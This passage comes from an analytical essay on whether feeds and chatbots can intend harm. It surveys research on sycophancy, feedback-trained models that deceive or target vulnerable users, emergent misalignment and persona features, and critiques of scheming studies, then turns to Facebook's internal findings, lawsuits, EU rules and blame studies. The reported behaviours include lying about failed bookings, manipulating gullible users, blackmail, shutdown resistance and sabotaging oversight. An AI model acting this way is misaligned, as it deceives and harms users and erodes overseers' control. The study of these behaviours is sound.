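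Generation may matter more once it extends to the videos. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) combines a generative recommender with software that makes personalised videos, and reports 5.46% more advertising revenue than an older system. In the story of the fitness videos, whoever uploaded the last clips may have hoped to change the man. If a recommender had made those clips, there might be no uploader whose intent could be malicious.

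### Training chatbots to win approval

Chatbots have the abilities that these feeds lack, and companies have begun to train them on users' reactions, as platforms train feeds. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version aimed to please users, including by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

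OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, and says it will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should weaken the incentive to please users in the moment, but it may strengthen the incentive to change them, since the simulated recommenders that changed their users did so to get later clicks.

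A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported more extreme behaviour in simulation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the model and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on the ratings. They point out that recommender systems commonly learn in the same way, from repeated deployment or from simulated users.

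Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell the user that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, simulated users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them.

The researchers then gave this weakness to only 2% of the therapy users, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and advise the others properly. It could tell the two groups apart because the researchers had put hints in the vulnerable users' background information that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users may be harder to identify.

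The rewards suggest that the model was seeking approval rather than trying to harm vulnerable users. Each therapy conversation lasted for a single reply, which the user rated immediately, so the model gained nothing if the user then took drugs. Under the causal definition of intent, the model would have intended to get the approval, and the harm would be a side effect.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. This comes closer to using harm as a means, because the harmful act itself helped to produce the reward, though Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

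They also gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but the most noticeable pattern was that the models justified whatever had earned reward. The models often scored no worse on standard tests of flattery and toxicity than they had before training.

Whether a model learns to target people depends on the information it has about them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained another small model on simulated users, up to half of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault.

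For every 10 percentage points the researchers added to the share of validation-seekers, the model cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the posters whom Reddit had found at fault. The increase held even for posters who asked it to be honest. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it was more likely to clear both. When the researchers stated each user's goal in words during training, the model mostly targeted validation-seekers instead of clearing more posters in general. It cleared validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and cleared the other at-fault posters less often than the untrained model did.

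A feed keeps long records of each user, which may bring it closer to the case where a learner can tell people apart. But clicks are less reliable evidence of what someone wants than a stated goal. Both experiments also used small models and simulated people.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a more complete loop that might occur, in which agreeable replies bring a troubled user back, he reveals more each time, and the system eventually exploits his worries to steer him towards a hidden objective. The paper presents this as a mechanism to test and says that existing studies do not establish all of it.

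### Models that act as if they were hostile

Language models have also behaved in hostile ways without being rewarded for hostility. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it further training on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code as the answers. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

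Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% for eight selected questions and 6% for a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented essentially the same code as material for a security course, so the implied intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

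Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and cars (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers without giving it bad examples to copy. This result is more relevant to recommender systems, which also learn from rewards. However, the researchers rewarded wrong answers directly, which a platform does not do when it rewards clicks. When they studied models that exploited flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment.

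Their definition of misalignment includes "malicious intent to harm or control humans", but a language model graded the answers from their text, so a high score shows only that the answers read as malicious.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning and found a feature, or pattern of activity, that they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Some reasoning models wrote of adopting a "bad boy persona". About 200 harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour after the insecure-code training. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later work in which, after such repairs, models passed general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data.

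The feature seems to come from human writing about bad people. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) made ordinary models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening single features. They traced those features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did.

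Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before any fine-tuning on harmful data. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and injecting it into the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The study covers only one model. In that model, the security-course version of the code led to at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure version.

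On this account, fine-tuning brings out a malicious character that the model could already simulate. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

A high "evil" score for a model's text does not show that the model has malicious goals. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers steered a model in an "evil" direction and gave it the start of a sentence about a man called Alex who wants revenge. The model's continuation, in which Alex tortures people for fun, scored 94.8 out of 100 for evil, but a horror writer could have written the same passage.

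Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for something like wants in language models. They repeatedly offered models a choice between two tasks and found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted their choices. In one model, adjusting the activity along this direction also controlled its choices. Harmless tasks scored higher along this direction than harmful ones when the model answered as its usual assistant, and lower when the prompt told it to play an evil character. The researchers found no clear sign of an underlying preference that stayed the same across roles.

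Asking a model about itself is not a reliable way to tell whether it is misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model separately on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI or of a misaligned AI fitted it better. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice chose the aligned one every time. Yet for more than 90% of the test questions, the legal and security versions gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

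### Lessons from ape language

Researchers can also read too much into what a model does. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers grew attached to their animals, noted down impressive signs and had no agreed test for language. Enthusiasm collapsed after psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

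Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that studies of scheming rely too much on anecdotes, often lack proper controls, do not define what would count as scheming, and use mentalistic language that the findings do not justify. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and the models did, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. In another, a model blackmailed an employee in a fictional story that closed off other ways of reaching its goal.

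Other studies report that a model given conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver between them without alarming anyone.

They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, which is little evidence of his own desires or how he will behave offstage. They do not dismiss the risk, and they praise Betley and colleagues for testing carefully when the harmful behaviour does and does not appear.

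In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model that researchers had given a harmful hidden objective. People who saw warnings about its tactics shifted 78% less towards the objective than people who saw none. The experiment is evidence that a model can influence people towards such an objective, but not that it would adopt one by itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour.

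Summerfield and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably take a functionalist view, on which behaviour that suggests an intention can justify attributing one. The comparison with an actor is also weak because we can compare an actor's performance with the rest of his life, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed self behind a model's roles. If there are only roles, the current role's goals may be the best candidate for what the system wants while that role lasts. Unlike an actor who only pretends to commit a burglary, an agent that can send messages or run code also acts on the world when it plays a role.

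### Telling a role, a goal and malice apart

Suppose a chatbot keeps telling a lonely man that his friends despise him, and he rates these replies highly. The chatbot might have learned to play a cruel character or to pursue high ratings, or it might want him to suffer. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by changing the circumstances and giving the system time to adapt.

| Change | If it is playing a role | If its goal is high ratings | If it is malicious |
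|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives it a kind character | The remarks stop | The remarks continue | The remarks continue |
| It gets high ratings whatever it writes | The remarks continue | It has no reason to go on | The remarks continue |
| It learns that the remarks only amuse him | The remarks continue | The remarks continue if the ratings stay high | It looks for something that hurts |

The evidence on emergent misalignment best fits the explanation that the model is playing a role, since its hostility rises and falls with features that represent a character. The behavior of the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained is consistent with a learned goal, though the researchers did not test how the chatbots would behave if approval were guaranteed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in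 August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a test scored them.

The third row matters most for malice, and none of these experiments tested it. Most of the hostile answers were replies to isolated questions, so the model had no particular victim whose life it could follow or try to make worse.

The categories can also overlap. Fine-tuning may fix a role so firmly that changing the prompt does not remove it. If the role also made the system keep track of one person and find new ways to hurt him, the system would meet the functionalist's conditions for malice, though none of these tests could show whether it felt anything.

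Evidence from inside a model could help answer whether it wants to harm users. Gilg and colleagues' method could show whether a model ranks a user's distress above their wellbeing, and whether it does so in every role or only when a prompt asks for cruelty. The method would be harder to apply to a recommender that produces only scores or item codes, because it has no roles to compare.

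## The intentions of companies, designers and people who game the feed

Lawyers can question the people who built an engagement ranker and the outsiders who exploit it, although nobody can question the ranker itself about why it chose a clip. Any of these people might intend harm or contribute to it unintentionally.

Lawyers usually distinguish four states of mind. The robber who knocks out the watchman acts with intent, and the baker whose vans wake the family next door acts with knowledge. Someone is reckless if he knowingly takes a serious risk without a good reason, and negligent if he misses a risk that a careful person would have noticed. The table gives examples of evidence for each.

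| Decision | Intent to harm | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | The plan works only if users suffer | Earlier results show that this objective causes the harm | Staff warn of the harm and nobody checks | Nobody considers what the objective might reward |
| Setting a weight | Engineers raise it because it upsets people | Tests show more abuse at the higher weight | Staff predict more abuse and managers launch without a test | Tests measure only clicks and minutes |
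| Reading internal warnings | Executives use a finding to target vulnerable users | Executives read the finding and believe it | Executives stop the research to avoid learning more | Managers have no system for passing findings on |
| Keeping a design | The company keeps it for the sake of the harm | The company accepts the harm as a cost | The company suspects harm and never investigates | Nobody reviews the design after launch |
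| Gaming the feed from outside | A recruiter writes that he wants converts to violence | A page owner sees readers acting on his threats and keeps posting | A page owner posts rumours he suspects are false, for advertising money | A user shares a false story without checking it |

A warning is evidence only of what the people who received it knew. If a data scientist reports a harm to her manager and the manager never passes the report on, the chief executive may not know about the harm. The company may still be negligent for letting the report go no further.

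### What Facebook's staff found

Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, is the best-documented case. Journalists obtained internal papers in 2020, and a former employee, Frances Haugen, released many more in 2021.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post* in October 2021 that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts in 2017. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content,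 and were as active as before.

The 2017 exchange shows that some staff were aware of a risk, but not that they thought it serious or that anyone with the power to stop the launch had heard about it. After the 2019 finding, the company was close to knowing that the risk was real, and it kept a reduced weight on the angry face for about another year.

Activity did not fall when the weight on angry reactions went to zero, so Facebook had not needed the anger to keep people on the site. But if executives in 2018 left the weight in place because they thought angry reactions kept users active, they used anger as a means, even though they were wrong about needing it.

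In May 2020 Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that a Facebook researcher had told colleagues in 2016 that 64% of all joins to extremist groups on the site came from the company's recommendation tools. Some of the people who joined might have found the groups anyway, and joining a group does not mean adopting its views.

In 2019 another researcher created an account for an invented conservative mother in North Carolina who had shown no interest in conspiracy theories. NBC News reported in 2021 that within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, the theory that a secret ring of child abusers holds power. Facebook banned QAnon groups in October 2020, and a spokesperson later said the study had helped inform the decision.

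Staff also proposed remedies. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, one would have reduced the spread of posts favoured by a small number of hyperactive users. Executives objected that it would be unfair to enthusiastic users and would affect conservative pages more than others. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved a version that was 80% weaker.

These objections matter because taking a risk is reckless only if there is no good reason for it, and fairness to users may be a good reason. It may also have been a convenient one, since the remedy might have reduced engagement. These reports describe people at Facebook who learned that the company's products were helping extremist groups grow and weighed this against other things they wanted, but none describes anyone there who wanted users to become extremists.

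A company that studies its own harms creates evidence that can be used against it in court. If courts punished only companies that knew about the harm they caused, companies would be safer not studying it. Negligence law also covers companies that did not investigate, but their ignorance is harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a memo.

### People who game the feed

In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, finished an internal report on troll farms, organisations that run networks of misleading accounts and pages. According to Karen Hao's 2021 article in *MIT Technology Review*, pages run from Eastern Europe, mostly Kosovo and Macedonia, reached about 140 million Americans a month. Three-quarters of those people followed none of the pages, and saw the posts because Facebook's ranking system had put the posts in their feeds. The operators had learned which kinds of posts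 ranked highly, and they copied posts that had already done well.

Operators like these often want only advertising money, but others have political aims. In February 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three Russian organisations, including the Internet Research Agency, with interfering in American politics. The indictment quotes instructions to the agency's staff to criticise Hillary Clinton and to support Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. Such written instructions are about the clearest evidence of intent there is, but the campaign may have had very little effect. Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) compared American Twitter users' exposure to the agency's accounts with changes in their survey answers. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and attitudes, polarisation or voting.

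Someone who games a feed may need to post very little if the system amplifies it. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a rating site with 50 items, on which most users preferred to review whatever already had a high average. One malicious reviewer posted just two ratings, the highest for the worst item and the lowest for the best. They report that this did more damage than spreading false ratings across many items, because spreading them partly evened out the differences in visibility that the attacker needed. The damage was greatest when the items had few honest reviews and much smaller when they had many.

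The simulation is simple, and a site that ranks by star ratings differs from a feed that ranks by predicted engagement. But a new or obscure subject on a feed also has few honest signals, so a small group that cares intensely about it can supply most of the signals. The malicious reviewer influences other users through honest people, who review the item because the site displays it prominently, and neither they nor the software needs to share his aim.

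The company's position changes when it learns that people are gaming its feed. Before Allen's report, Facebook's staff might have said that outsiders had deceived them, but afterwards they knew that the ranking itself was giving troll farms most of their audience.

### Suits over extremist violence

In the United States, most suits against platforms over extremist violence have failed before a court examined what the companies knew. One obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Another is the need to show that the platform caused the harm.

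In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services and that the recommendation algorithms had promoted its videos. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that aiding an attack requires conscious and culpable participation in it. It said the algorithms appeared to match any content with any user likely to view it, and described the companies' relationship with the group as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The Court suggested that the outcome might differ if a platform had deliberately promoted a particular terrorist group.

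The companies' indifference helped them because the law in question punishes people who help terrorists on purpose. That indifference might have counted against them under a law about careless design.

In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of the pastor Clementa Pinckney claimed that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Dylann Roof, who murdered her father and eight other Black worshippers at a church in Charleston in 2015. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims, and compared sorting posts to a newspaper editor's decisions about where to place articles. It also found that she had not plausibly alleged that Roof's use of Facebook caused the murders.

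The comparison with an editor is hard to reconcile with *Taamneh*. An editor usually chooses an article for what it says, whereas the Supreme Court had treated the algorithms as recommending content without regard to what it was. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court used the comparison against a platform. TikTok had recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, to a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, who died trying it. The court reasoned that if a platform's choices about what to recommend are its own expression, Section 230 does not protect them, because they are not merely somebody else's content. It added that the case might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching. The court let her mother's suit continue without deciding what TikTok had known or intended.

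Payton Gendron killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022. KSL's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* reports that he later said in court that he had "believed what I read online and acted out of hate". Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies in *Patterson v. Meta*. They accepted that the companies were not liable for publishing racist posts, but argued that the companies had designed addictive products that radicalised him.

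A New York appeals court rejected this argument in July 2025 by three votes to two. In *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) quotes the majority's remark that nobody could plausibly claim Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had been addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos". This shows that the content mattered, but not that the design was irrelevant. The families could answer that a system is dangerous precisely because it would promote racist content as hard as cat videos.

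On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, on different grounds. According to WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026), the majority found that the families had not identified the addictive features of some services, such as Discord and 4chan, clearly enough. For Meta, Google, Snap and Reddit, it found that the families had not adequately alleged that the shooting was a foreseeable result of the design. The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* quotes the majority's statement that Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". It also says the ruling left those companies' immunity under Section 230 in place, but WXXI News says the court did not decide the Section 230 question.

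Judge Jenny Rivera, dissenting, thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice. Much depends on what the companies had to foresee. Nobody at Meta could have predicted this attack by this man, but someone who had read that recommendations accounted for most new memberships in extremist groups could have predicted that a few of the people who joined would become violent.

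Two women have sued Meta, claiming that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages during the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that they asked a federal appeals court to rehear the case and that Meta opposed the request, relying on the court's reading of Section 230.

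### A jury's answer on malice

Juries have examined the companies' state of mind in suits about addiction among young people, not extremism. In the first of these suits to reach a verdict in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts.

Her lawyers showed jurors internal Meta documents. One, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), reads, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another recorded that 11-year-olds, who were too young for Instagram's rules, were four times as likely to return to it as to competing apps. According to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*, Zuckerberg acknowledged that documents showed the company knew children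 under 13 were using the app, and said he had wished for faster progress in identifying them. The documents are good evidence that Meta wanted to attract and keep children, but wanting their attention is different from intending to harm them.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, of which Meta must pay 70%. MLex reports that jurors also found that the companies knew or should reasonably have known that their apps were dangerous to minors. That wording covers both knowledge and negligence, so it is unclear from the finding which the jurors had in mind.

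California allows punitive damages only when a plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The jury found that the plaintiff had proved this against both companies. It added $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta was to pay $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

Accounts of the jury's answer differ. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) says that the jury found malice. *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube*, a press release from the plaintiff's side in The National Law Review, says "malice, oppression, and fraud". CBS News says "malice, oppression or fraud", which matches the statute. Under the "or" wording, a juror could answer yes without believing that anyone at Meta was malicious.

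A separate finding of malice would not have settled whether the companies were malicious in the everyday sense either. California's Civil Code defines malice as conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury, or "despicable" conduct carried on with wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Oppression also requires conscious disregard, and fraud requires deliberate deceit or concealment. The jury's yes therefore implies at least that the companies knowingly disregarded people's rights or safety, or deceived them, but it does not imply ill will towards Kaley or any other user.

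The jury split ten to two on questions of negligence, according to an earlier Daily Journal report. In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley regardless of the content she saw, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July.

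A second Los Angeles trial could have tested the answer, but it never reached a verdict. Meta settled with both plaintiffs in October, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

A New Mexico court made a clearer finding of intent, but about deception. In September 2026, jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders were misleading, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). The state had complained mainly about privacy, but also accused the company of lying about how it handled hate speech and of tolerating hate speech when this helped its profits. Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion and wrote that Facebook's deception was intentional, as WSVN's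 *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports. Meta says it will appeal. A company that lies about a harm usually knows about it, so such findings are evidence that the company knew of the harm, but they do not show that it wanted the harm.

### European rules on objectives, effects and risk

The European Union's AI Act relies less on proof of a company's intentions. Article 5, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

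Because the ban covers effects, a regulator does not have to prove that someone planned to distort behaviour. Under the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the significant harm either. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone planning it, for instance from training data or by exploiting human feedback, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have a purpose. A long-horizon recommender that learned to provoke users could therefore fall within the ban.

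The guidelines give personalised recommendations as an example of lawful persuasion when the recommendations are based on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. Many feeds fall between lawful persuasion and manipulation, since users have some controls but little idea how the ranking works.

The ban would be hard to apply to the man with the fitness videos. A regulator would have to link the feed to a decision he would not otherwise have made, and a change of opinion may not lead to any decision for years. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* identified this gap in the 2023 draft and proposed extending the ban to distorted preferences, but the final text still refers to behaviour.

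The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, applies to feeds more directly. All platforms except the smallest must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also

- assess at least once a year the serious risks that their services create, including risks to elections, public security, minors and mental health, and consider how their recommender systems affect those risks
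- examine how deliberate manipulation of the service, such as fake accounts, affects them
- take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, which may include changing the recommender system
- offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user.

Companies must assess whether their ranking helps extremists and record the answer, so a company that never asked can't use ignorance as an excuse. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for intentional or negligent breaches. But the law requires companies to take reasonable measures without requiring those measures to succeed, and companies make the first assessment of their own risks.

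### When nobody could have predicted the harm

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use will do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or controlled.
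3. So nobody is responsible for some of what such a machine does.

A common reply is that somebody always chose to deploy the machine. Engineers could not have listed the articles that the program in the user-tampering simulation would choose, but an engineer who released such a program to real users would know that its behavior was unpredictable. Similarly, people who keep tigers are responsible for bites they did not foresee, because they chose to keep a tiger. This reply challenges the first premise, because a person only needs to know that they are taking a risk to be responsible for it.

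The reply works less well for the bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform, because nobody had an obvious reason to expect their effect. Matthias's gap seems real there, but only until somebody measures that effect. If the gap lasts for years, it is usually because somebody decided not to measure the effect.

The reply supports holding the company responsible for releasing the system and leaving it running, but it doesn't show that the company intended every result. In a large company, the choice to deploy may also be split among many people, each of whom approved a small change and saw only part of the evidence. Each of them could then bear a little of the blame, or the company could bear it as a whole.

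### Whether a company can intend

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can have intentions of its own if it forms beliefs and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them. They don't think this requires a group mind over and above the members. Their main argument is that a group cannot always take its views directly from the majority of its members. Suppose three executives vote on whether to change a feed, and agree to change it only if the feed causes harm and the change would work.

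| Executive | Does the feed cause harm? | Would the change work? | Should we make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The views that win a majority are inconsistent, even though each executive's own views are consistent. To act rationally, the company needs a rule for settling such conflicts. For example, the executives could vote only on the reasons and accept what follows from them. The company would then make the change even though two of the three executives opposed it. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, and that a group can be responsible for what it does.

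On this view Meta could intend to keep teenagers on Instagram as a matter of policy, through its targets, budgets and promotions, even if some of the executives carrying it out disliked it. It could also disregard a risk that no single employee fully understood. If malice requires hatred, it is harder to attribute to a company, since nothing in a voting rule or a budget resembles a feeling. Sceptics about group agency reply that talk of a company's intention is only shorthand for what its managers and staff intend.

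In California, a company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice, oppression or fraud, or authorised or approved such conduct by someone else. It can therefore argue in its defence that the people who knew were too junior for the rule to apply.

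## What talk of malicious algorithms does to blame, prediction and repair

Software cannot be a defendant, so courts have to look for the people behind a harmful feed. Everyday complaints such as "the algorithm wants you angry" can leave out the engineers, managers and uploaders. Such complaints may affect whom listeners blame, what they expect the system to do next and what they try to fix.

Anthropomorphising a non-human thing means describing it as if it had a human mind. One explanation for the habit, reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), is that an ancestor who mistook a wind-blown bush for a predator lost little, while one who missed a real predator could die. People don't always mean such descriptions literally. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio,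 Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a distinction between "anthropomorphism of convenience", which is shorthand for technical behaviour, and a real belief that a machine thinks and feels. Someone who says the feed wants anger may only mean that angry posts rank highly in it.

### Does human-like language move blame?

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and credited it to an algorithm. A Paris art collective had selected, printed and sold the image, apparently using code by a teenage programmer, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used the case to test whether wording affects how people assign credit and blame. Some participants read that a human artist had used an AI as a tool, and others that the AI was itself the artist. Those who read about an AI artist gave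 the AI more responsibility and the human artist less. They also gave more to the technologist who had written the learning algorithm, whose role is closest to that of a platform's engineers.

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested a case closer to a feed. In the study, 101 people read about a video company whose AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. In one version, the AI was named Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants divided the responsibility among the AI, the team managing it, the programmer, the company and the government. They assigned more to the AI and less to the company when the AI was Tony than when it was nameless. However, these differences were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in just the predicted direction.

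The fixed total also matters, because every point given to the AI has to be taken from somebody else. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's blame separately. The AI with a name and hobbies again received more blame, but the company did not receive less.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put people in hospital. In one version the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. Petersen and Almor conclude that the first wording led people to hold the company less responsible, based on a statistical model that also includes participants' experience with AI. In the plain averages, people who read the first wording held the company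 slightly more responsible.

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 Americans read several pages about either language models or recommender systems, in human-like or plain wording. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording made no detectable difference to the rankings. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session could change some opinions.

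The table compares the agent-like wording with the plain wording. The figures for the art experiment are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People | Responsibility of the AI | Responsibility of its makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, AI art | about 320 | up by about 0.3 | technologist up by about 0.35 |
| Joo, separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 163 | 3.03 against 2.36 | company 6.04 against 5.63, not significant |
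| Joo, shares of 100% | 101 | 10.2% against 5.8% | company 23.2% against 29.5% |
| Petersen and Almor, ratings from 1 to 100 | 122 | 50 against 49 | company 72 against 69 |
| Hou and colleagues, rankings | 718 | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

Describing an AI as an agent can make people blame it somewhat more. The evidence that its makers then escape blame is weak, and even Tony received only a tenth of the responsibility. But none of these experiments described an AI as malicious. Tony was "a fun-loving guy", and Dr. A.I. tried to give good advice. Readers might blame a malicious AI more than one that made a mistake, or the word "malicious" might prompt them to ask who built it.

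### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

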